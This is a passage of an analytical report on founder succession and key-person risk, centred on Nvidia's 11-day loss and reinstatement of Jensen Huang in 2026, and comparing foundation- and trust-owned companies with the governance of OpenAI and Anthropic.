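Nvidia had no formal succession plan, Inquisitr reported. One would have been hard to improvise, because Huang's direct reports each knew a part of the business well but none had practised running all of it. He had as many as 60 of them, according to *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Kahn, 2026). John Coffee of Columbia Law School said in *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (Cameron, 2026) that Huang had "seemingly deliberately refused to create any number two".

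On 17 November, Jones told analysts that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, who he said had broken the company's code of conduct. Six days later, Nvidia announced that its directors had voted unanimously to bring him back as president, chief executive and director. Kress went back to being only finance chief, and Jones stayed as chair.

### What Huang's departure cost shareholders

Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% when the market opened on 12 November and closed down 4.34% at $166.19, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Singh's *Jensen Huang is Back* (2026) equated a later rise of about $41 a share with roughly $1 trillion, which implies about 24 billion shares. The closing fall of $7.54 a share was therefore worth about $180 billion, and the fall at the day's low about $580 billion.

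The table uses the same number of shares. The closing prices for 11, 20 and 23 November come from the reported percentage changes, so they are approximate.

| Close of trading | What had happened | Share price | Change in Nvidia's value since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 November | Five days of reports about Huang | About $174 | |
| 12 November | Huang resigned | $166.19 | Down about $180 billion |
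| 20 November | The board had ruled out his return | About $126 | Down about $975 billion |
| 23 November | The board reinstated him | About $164 | Up about $930 billion |

Huang's value to Nvidia could be estimated at $180 billion, based on the day he left, or about five times that, based on the day he returned. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, used the second figure and pointed out that it was about a quarter of Nvidia's value that Monday. There are good reasons to distrust both estimates.

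Investors had been expecting bad news for days. If D is the full effect of losing Huang and investors already thought there was a probability q that he would go, the announcement moves the price by only

(1 − q) × D

If investors had put the chance of his resignation at 75% the night before, a fall of 4.3% on the day would mean a full effect of about 17%, but nobody knows what chance they had assigned. Measuring from the start of the scandal does not solve the problem, because the reports also raised the risk that Washington would restrict Nvidia's sales to China, as JPMorgan's analysts said before he resigned. Inquisitr put the loss over the whole week of reports at about $515 billion, but that includes the effects of both his possible departure and the possible restrictions.

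The price on 12 November must also have included some chance that he would return. And a fall of 4.3% isn't far outside the ordinary range for a volatile chip company. The share prices of Nvidia's competitors are better evidence that investors were reacting to something at Nvidia itself. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost only 0.35% that day, while the chip makers AMD and Broadcom gained more than 5% each. Investors seem to have expected some customers to switch to them.

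The much larger fall over the following week may have had other causes. Nvidia's results on 17 November beat expectations, but its shares still dropped, along with much of the market. Chittum (2026), in *A selloff, a POTUS, or a recession*, asks whether Huang's absence caused the wider fall or merely gave his supporters an argument for bringing him back. Investors were already uneasy about how much of the demand for Nvidia's chips came from companies that Nvidia was financing. On the day Huang returned, the S&P 500 rose 4.7% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 6.5%, which fits either explanation, especially since Nvidia is a large part of both indexes.

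Nvidia's market value was also about the same at the close of the first day without Huang as at the close of the day he returned. If he was worth a trillion dollars, either investors badly underestimated him on 12 November or the company lost about that much value for other reasons before he came back.

### Why the board took him back

After a series of discussions with Huang, Nvidia's directors said they were satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. They also said advice from senior levels of the US government had made them confident that he was not a security risk. OpenAI's board had cited a lack of candour when it dismissed Sam Altman three years earlier.

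Kahn reported that Donald Trump phoned into a board meeting to argue for Huang. Trump told CNBC afterwards that he had convinced the directors. On the day of the resignation, he had said that only Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, could take Huang's place. *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026) also lists the share price, a petition with more than 180,000 signatures, pressure from technology executives, and the lack of a successor.

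The search had gone badly. According to the Financial Times, the board had approached Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm and spent seven years at Nvidia. On the day of Huang's return, Haas extended his contract at Arm to 2033. Some people doubted that Kress knew the technology well enough to do the job permanently.

Experts on corporate governance disagreed about whether the directors had behaved badly. Umesh Ramakrishnan, who co-founded an executive search firm, told Kahn that they had publicly shown their incompetence by reversing their most important decision within six days. Jesse Fried, the Harvard professor who criticised OpenAI's board for acting against its investors, thought Nvidia's directors had done their duty, because the market reacted so positively.

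Fried is right that the rise in the share price shows what shareholders wanted. But they had no specific alternative to Huang, so their reaction is weak evidence of whether they would have preferred him to an experienced deputy whom the board had prepared for years. The directors also decided to reinstate him before their own investigation had finished. They acted on Sunday 22 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026), and the inquiry was still open on 27 November.

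In *Jensen Huang was gone for 11 days* (2026), Petrone, an adviser to chief executives, sums up what went wrong: "A CEO nobody can replace is a CEO nobody can refuse." Directors who have a successor ready can ask hard questions, because the company will survive if the answers are bad. Huang's board had no successor ready, so it could justify to shareholders a decision to refuse him only if keeping him would cost more than losing him. On the market's figures, losing him would cost close to a trillion dollars.

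Key-person risk can therefore give a founder control even without extra votes. OpenAI's board might have lost because of its complicated structure, a hostile investor or a badly prepared case. Nvidia had ordinary shares, its scandal was known worldwide, and no rival had offered to hire all its staff, but its board held out only a week longer than OpenAI's.

Nvidia's policy of financing its customers may also have depended on Huang. Chittum reports that Kress had shown some willingness to reconsider it during the 11 days, and that Huang's return made a change less likely. Many AI start-ups rely on Nvidia's financing and chips, so a sudden change of leader at a supplier can affect companies whose own founders are staying.

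After Huang returned, Nvidia said a new committee of independent directors would oversee export controls and national security, and it would hire its first chief compliance officer. Petrone points out that these measures limit the chief executive's conduct but do nothing to provide a replacement.

### Handovers at Google and Google DeepMind

Larry Page and Sergey Brin stepped down as chief executive and president of Alphabet on 3 December 2019. They wrote in a public letter that Alphabet and Google no longer needed two chief executives and a president. Sundar Pichai, who had already run Google for four years, became chief executive of Alphabet as well. Investors showed little concern, and the shares rose by just under 2% the next day.

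Page had withdrawn from most public duties well before the announcement, and Pichai already ran Google's advertising business, which made nearly all of the money, so investors learned very little from the news. The small rise in the share price therefore doesn't show that Page and Brin had stopped mattering. Most of the handover had happened in stages since 2015, and both founders kept their votes and board seats.

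Koray Kavukcuoglu has led Google DeepMind since August 2026, when he replaced its founder, Demis Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in its early years, became its chief technology officer and had also been Google's chief AI architect since 2025. He therefore already knew the laboratory's models and staff when he took over, and there was no interim leader.

Google could do this without winning a shareholder vote or persuading a separate board because Hassabis worked for Pichai. The change came at a less comfortable time than the one in 2019. It's too recent to judge by the laboratory's work, since a large model takes many months to plan and train.

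The two handovers at Google depended on a senior person who already did much of the job. Such a person is easier to find in a large group, where someone can run a big division for years without threatening the leader. A start-up with 50 employees has no division where a successor could gain that experience.

### Emergency plans and named deputies

An emergency succession plan names the person who takes over the same day if the chief executive cannot work. It should also settle who can sign contracts and approve payments, who tells regulators and large customers, and how long the arrangement lasts. A long-term plan prepares several candidates over years. Nvidia found an interim chief within hours but had nobody ready to follow her.

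Many boards neglect both. In 2010 Stanford University's Rock Center and the search firm Heidrick & Struggles surveyed 140 chief executives and directors in North America. More than half of the companies could not name an immediate successor, and boards spent an average of about two hours a year on succession. The survey is old, and large companies have probably improved since, but one of the most valuable companies in the world was still unprepared in 2026.

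Petrone suggests asking directors to name someone inside the company who could run it immediately and whom the top team would follow. The second condition is harder to meet. Mira Murati was a capable interim chief executive of OpenAI in 2023, but she was soon working to bring Altman back. Before any crisis, directors could privately ask a deputy whether he or she would take the job and defend the board's decision in public.

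An AI developer's plan also needs to specify who would make release decisions, who could pause a training run that is going wrong, and who may access the weights. OpenAI's rules let the chief executive delegate release decisions, so Altman could name a stand-in now. A sensible default would be to postpone new releases until the stand-in has read the test results and the safety committee has agreed. The delay would cost a few weeks of revenue and might help a rival, but a new leader is most likely to make a serious mistake in the first few days.

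Founders have reasons to resist succession planning. If a deputy is ready to run the company, the board could also replace the founder with that deputy. A founder who is confident of doing the job best may honestly see the preparation as a waste of a good executive's time. A succession plan therefore limits founder control as well as key-person risk, and a board that leaves the planning to the founder will probably not get a plan.

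### Insurance and key-person clauses

Key-person insurance is a life policy, sometimes with disability cover, that a company buys on someone it depends on. The company receives any payout. Venture capital investors often require young companies to buy it, because a $20 million payout could keep a small team going for a year while it looks for a new leader.

Insurance does much less for a large company. The biggest life policies on record are worth around $250 million, about 0.14% of the value Nvidia lost by the close on 12 November. Insurance also pays nothing when a healthy person resigns over a scandal, after a quarrel with the board or to join a competitor, and most departures at AI developers have been of those kinds.

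Lenders and investors can protect themselves with key-person clauses. A loan agreement may name one or more people and treat their departure as a default unless the company finds an acceptable replacement within, say, 90 days. Investment funds commonly have a clause that stops the managers from making new investments if a named partner leaves, until the investors agree on what to do next.

Such a clause gives a company a strong reason to prepare a deputy, but the lender may demand its money in the same month that the founder dies, when the company is least able to borrow elsewhere. A clause that also covers dismissal protects the founder against the board. If a developer owes $10 billion under an agreement that names its chief executive, directors who want to remove that person must first find the money or persuade the lender, and the lender has no duty to consider whether the chief executive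 was releasing dangerous models. A board could reduce the problem by agreeing only to clauses limited to death and disability, or by getting the lender to approve a deputy in advance.

### What investors learn beforehand

American securities rules require listed companies to describe their main risks and to report a chief executive's departure within four business days, but not to publish a succession plan. Until 2009, companies could usually keep shareholder proposals about succession planning off the ballot by classifying them as ordinary business. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission then changed their position because poor succession planning could threaten a company's survival.

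Many companies warn investors that they depend on specific people. Tesla's annual reports, for example, state that the company is "highly dependent on the services of Elon Musk" and that he does not give it all his time. The same is true of SpaceX, which made his very large performance award depend on his continued employment. Investors who bought the shares accepted that they could not dismiss the founder and that the company would struggle to replace him.

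Anthropic's prospectus cites the company's dependence on its seven co-founders as one reason to give them control. The risk is spread over more people than at SpaceX, and if Dario Amodei died, the trust's directors would have the main say in choosing his successor. But if the seven co-founders are distinctly equipped for the job, their successors will be less so, and the prospectus sets no test that a new chief executive would have to pass.

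Warnings of this kind let investors pay less for the shares, but they don't make anyone better prepared. The public had known for ten months that Nvidia lacked a clear successor when the company needed one. Risk warnings are less useful to employees, customers and people a model might harm, because they can't offset the risk by paying less for shares. They would learn more if a developer published who would take over its release decisions, though a board might reasonably worry that competitors would then try to hire that person.

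## What older companies show about outlasting a founder

A succession plan covers one change of leader. Some founders planned for every later change too, by leaving their votes to a foundation or trust with a written purpose. The Danish brewer Carlsberg has had such an owner since the 1880s. OpenAI and Anthropic have borrowed from these arrangements, but their versions are too new to have much of a record.

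### Danish companies owned by foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body that holds a controlling stake in a business. It has no owners, so nobody can sell it or keep its profits. It usually spends its dividends on research or charity, and its charter usually makes the company's survival a priority. J.C. Jacobsen, who founded Carlsberg, set one up in 1876 to support science, and left it his brewery after a long quarrel with his son. The foundation now has about three-quarters of Carlsberg's votes and around 30% of the shares.

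Most of these foundations' boards choose their own new members. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, the board picks most of its members and employees elect the rest. But at the Carlsberg Foundation, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the five directors from among its own members, so the brewery's managers can't choose them. A government agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises industrial foundations and can remove unfit directors.

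*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish companies owned by foundations with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, against 10% for the others. This is equivalent to losing 3% of companies a year instead of 5.6%. The paper acknowledges that part of the gap arises because founders usually donate a business that has already succeeded. Foundation-owned companies were also much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38. After allowing for size and profits, they were no less likely than family-owned companies to close or merge.

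Managers were less likely to leave foundation-owned companies than similar companies with other owners. After a year of losses, this difference disappeared, and managers at foundation-owned companies became more likely to leave than those at family businesses. The data don't separate resignations from dismissals, but the pattern suggests that foundations find it easier than families do to replace a failing manager, who in a family business may be a relative.

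Profitability is only a control variable in this study. An earlier study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen did at least as well as other listed companies. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen later compared more than 100 foundation-owned companies with one another and found higher profits where the foundation kept more distance from the business, for example by sharing fewer directors with it. OpenAI has done the opposite, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

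Most of this research comes from Thomsen and colleagues in Copenhagen, who added in a *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund their project. The findings rest largely on official registers and company accounts, so the funding is no reason to dismiss them, but researchers with other funding have done much less work on the question.

### How a foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's directors

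After Novo Nordisk's share price began falling in mid-2024, the Foundation asked for more seats on the company's board and a faster change of chief executive, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. The company replaced its chief executive in 2025. Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had run Novo Nordisk until 2016, joined the company's board as an observer.

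The two boards then disagreed about how many directors to change. The company's board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the Foundation wanted a much larger change (Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors*). On 21 October 2025, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the chair, the vice-chair and the five other independent directors would leave. Only Kasim Kutay, who runs the Foundation's investment company, and four directors elected by employees would stay.

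Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair 24 days later. The result was never in doubt because the Foundation controls 77% of the votes, as Asianet Newsable noted. Fortune (2025) quoted someone with nearly 20 years' experience who could not recall such a large shake-up at a company that size.

The Foundation won because it could vote the directors out and few of them were its own people. The OpenAI Foundation can remove every director of OpenAI's business, but most of its members sit on that board and would be removing themselves. The business also depends more on its staff, who could leave if they objected to a new board, whereas a drug company would keep its patents and factories if its researchers left.

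Novo Nordisk's case is less reassuring about key-person risk. When the company was in trouble, its owner, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, turned to Sørensen, a former chief executive. He now chairs both the company and the foundation that is supposed to oversee it, though he has said he will stay for at most three years. The Foundation would find it harder to make a similar change if its own chair were the problem. Even Thomsen's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* cautions that foundation ownership needs exceptional leadership and robust governance.

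### The New York Times and a family's votes

Adolph Ochs bought The New York Times in 1896, and his descendants, the Sulzbergers, still control it. A family trust elects most of the directors because it holds most of a special class of shares, which makes up less than 1% of the company's stock. Heirs can benefit from the trust's dividends, but the trustees vote its shares as a single block, so family disagreements don't split the vote.

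The trustees must keep the shares and vote against any deal that would end their control of the newspaper, unless they decide the deal would better protect its independence. Relatives who hold such shares outside the trust must offer them to the family before selling to an outsider, and the shares lose their extra power if they leave the family. The trust ends 21 years after the death of the last of Ochs's daughter's descendants who were alive in December 1990, so it could last into the next century.

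The family has needed this discipline. In 2007, holders of about 42% of the ordinary shares withheld their votes from the directors they were entitled to elect, to protest the family's control. In 2009 the company suspended its dividend, cutting off income that some relatives depended on, but the family didn't sell.

The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, had spread its votes among many relatives and trusts. In 2007 Rupert Murdoch offered far more than the market price, and enough of them accepted for the sale to go through. As part of the deal, Murdoch agreed to a committee to protect the newspaper's editorial independence. The Journal's editor resigned under pressure about four months after the takeover, and the committee found out only afterwards.

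No AI developer has a family trust of this kind. Zuckerberg's and Musk's heirs could inherit votes without any duty to use them for a particular purpose or to vote together.

Family control still leaves the choice of leader to a small group. Orvil Dryfoos, who had married into the family, died in 1963 after two years as publisher. The family replaced him with Arthur Ochs Sulzberger, who was 37 and whom few people had considered ready. He ran the newspaper successfully for almost three decades, but the trust's rules could not have guaranteed that.

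### The Scott Trust and its endowment

C.P. Scott, the owner and long-serving editor of The Manchester Guardian (now The Guardian), died in January 1932, and his son, who had succeeded him as editor, drowned that April. The two deaths exposed the newspaper to heavy inheritance taxes. In 1936 another son, John Scott, gave up his shares to the Scott Trust, which was set up to keep the newspaper going. The trust has been a company since 2008, but its rules bar it from paying dividends, and its directors choose their own successors.

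The trust appoints the editor, who is otherwise free to run the newspaper. In 2015 journalists held an advisory ballot, and the trust appointed the winner, Katharine Viner. The trust has also overruled the business side. In 1966 the company's chairman, Laurence Scott, wanted to merge the loss-making newspaper with The Times, but the trust's chairman, his cousin Richard, refused.

Refusing was easier because another newspaper in the group made money. The trust later relied on profits from Auto Trader, a car sales business, and sold its remaining stake in 2014 for roughly £600 million. Its endowment is now worth more than £1 billion. In the year to March 2024, The Guardian's publisher spent about £37 million more than it took in. That is around 3% of the endowment, which a well-invested fund can afford.

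Separate funding was the main factor here, and no AI developer has enough of it. A trust spending at the same 3% rate would need more than $420 billion to cover what SpaceX's AI business invested in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation is very rich for a charity, but nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which would lose value if the foundation shut down a profitable product.

The endowment has not prevented every dispute about the trust's purpose. In December 2024 journalists went on strike over the planned sale of The Observer, the group's Sunday newspaper, to a small media company, but the trust approved the sale. Staff could reasonably ask why the trust's promise to protect The Guardian for ever did not extend to The Observer.

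### When an attorney general intervened at Hershey

A charitable trust controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and uses its income to run a school for children from poor families. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company so that the school would not depend on a single business. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them. A judge blocked the sale temporarily, and the trustees gave up.

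Outside enforcement stopped the trustees from selling, but it is less clear that it helped the charity. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that losing the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, and the trust was by far the largest shareholder. Fisher had also been defending local jobs, a cause that was popular with voters but was not the trust's main purpose.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could put similar pressure on the OpenAI Foundation, either for good reasons or because an election was near. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no comparable public supervisor, because it isn't a charity. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), Anthropic instead let groups of shareholders with large enough, long-held stakes enforce the trust's terms. Those shareholders would have little reason to sue trustees for being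 too generous to shareholders.

### Ben & Jerry's after its founders sold it

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield kept control of their ice cream company through shares with extra votes until Unilever bought it in 2000. From then on, the company's social mission depended on contracts. Nine of the 11 seats on its new board belonged to independent directors who chose one another's successors. These directors were responsible for the mission and the brand, and could block uses of the name that they reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

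Disputes stayed mostly private for two decades. The board says its objections persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008. Then in 2021 the independent directors decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so leaving the West Bank probably meant leaving Israel too.

Ben & Jerry's contracts with Unilever gave two groups authority over the same decision. In July 2021, the chief executive, who answered to Unilever, included a promise to stay in Israel in the company's announcement. The independent directors told NBC that this was not their position. When Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights the next year, the directors sued.

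The fight did lead to settlements in 2022 and 2023, in which Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups, and $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or support the farmers who grow them. The two sides have since gone back to court over whether Unilever paid.

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum then limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. It also introduced a new code of conduct, and the other independent directors left rather than sign it. That left two of the eight directors, both appointed by the owner.

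In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. The judge found that the merger agreement gave the directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board (Claims Journal 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*). They can still challenge the new eligibility rules. Days later, the company announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its charitable foundation. Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*).

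Magnum now accuses Mittal of appointing friends to the board and directing about $350,000 from the old foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her lawyer calls the accusations intimidation. Depending on whether they are true, either a board that picks its own members failed to police itself or the owner found a way to get rid of directors it could not legally dismiss.

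Scholars also disagree about who is to blame. Fried and Reiter blame directors who answered to nobody, while *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) blames a parent company that nobody could hold to its promises. Both explanations fit, since the directors could provoke Unilever without losing their seats. Unilever, in turn, controlled the money and the staff, so it could wait them out.

### Applying Ben & Jerry's to OpenAI and Anthropic

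Fried and Reiter found only three companies that raised money from investors and then let self-appointed people sacrifice profits for a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that such people can cause "double trouble" by harming investors and setting back their own mission.

According to Fried and Reiter, the directors of Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and of OpenAI in 2023 each ended up further from their goal than when they started. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk.

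They treat Novo Nordisk and Hershey as a different kind of company from OpenAI, because their owners need profits to pay for research or a school. Those foundations seldom have to choose between their purpose and profit. The OpenAI Foundation might have to, since benefiting humanity could mean giving up a profitable model.

They consider Anthropic safer for investors because shareholders could override the trust, an option they call a "kill switch". Under the charter they examined, some decisions could also require approval from 61% of the directors or from a director elected by investors. The trust's four of the seven seats make up only 57%, too few to reach 61% alone. They expect trustees to avoid provoking investors, and investors to leave the trust alone when humanity is plainly in danger, if only to avoid public criticism.

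Gioino's headline for an article about the May 2026 paper was that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission. That is out of date, because investors would now need the founders' agreement to override the trust.

Three cases can't support a general rule, and the paper's reading of them is disputable. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but it published disappointing results the same week. The paper counts Murati and Sutskever among the safety-minded people who left OpenAI, yet both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Ordinary boards can also fail badly. Nvidia's directors answered to shareholders, but they had no successor ready when Huang resigned in November 2026, and they took him back 11 days later. Fried also has a stake in the argument, having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of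 the Ben & Jerry's disputes, as the paper discloses.

The paper warns that if only one or two developers have people who can refuse profitable projects, other companies will take those projects up. This warning is harder to answer. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will voluntarily choose a structure that gives people this power, and Gioino notes that Sutskever and Murati did not adopt one when they started their own companies.

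### What AI developers have, and what they can't copy

The table compares the features that mattered in these cases with those at the two AI developers that have tried something similar.

| Feature | Where it mattered | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseers choose their own successors | Scott Trust, Novo Nordisk; failed at Ben & Jerry's | Yes | Yes |
| Money from outside the business | Scott Trust | Very little; the Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares | No; the company covers the trust's modest expenses |
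| Power to replace directors | Novo Nordisk | All directors | Four of seven seats |
| A public authority that can intervene | Hershey, Danish foundations | California and Delaware | No special supervisor |

Even a developer with all four would be a very different business from a brewery or a newspaper. Foundation-owned companies in Denmark financed 52% of their assets with shareholders' money, against 42% at other companies, and Thomsen and colleagues note that reluctance to admit new owners can leave them short of capital. In 2007, Carlsberg's foundation had to drop its requirement to own most of the company's shares so that the brewery could raise money for a large takeover. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars a year constantly faces pressure to loosen such rules.

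Survival is also a poor measure of success for an AI developer. Danish foundations exist partly to keep a company alive, so its survival shows that the structure worked. But OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to benefit humanity, which might one day require them to shrink, stop a project or close, and an owner devoted to preserving the company would be the wrong one to make that decision.

The famous examples probably also make trusts and foundations look more durable than they are. Carlsberg and The New York Times are easy to find because they survived, while few people remember trusts whose heirs sold out or foundations whose companies went bankrupt. The Danish data partly avoid this problem because they come from an official register, but the 2003 register omitted foundations that had already disappeared.

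Older companies also had time to change their leadership. Shareholders replaced Novo Nordisk's board in 24 days, which was fast for a company of its size, and the company could still sell its drugs afterwards. In that time, an AI developer could release a model's weights, which it could not then recall. The power to replace directors can therefore determine who makes the next release decision, but shareholders will usually use it too late to reverse a release that has already happened.
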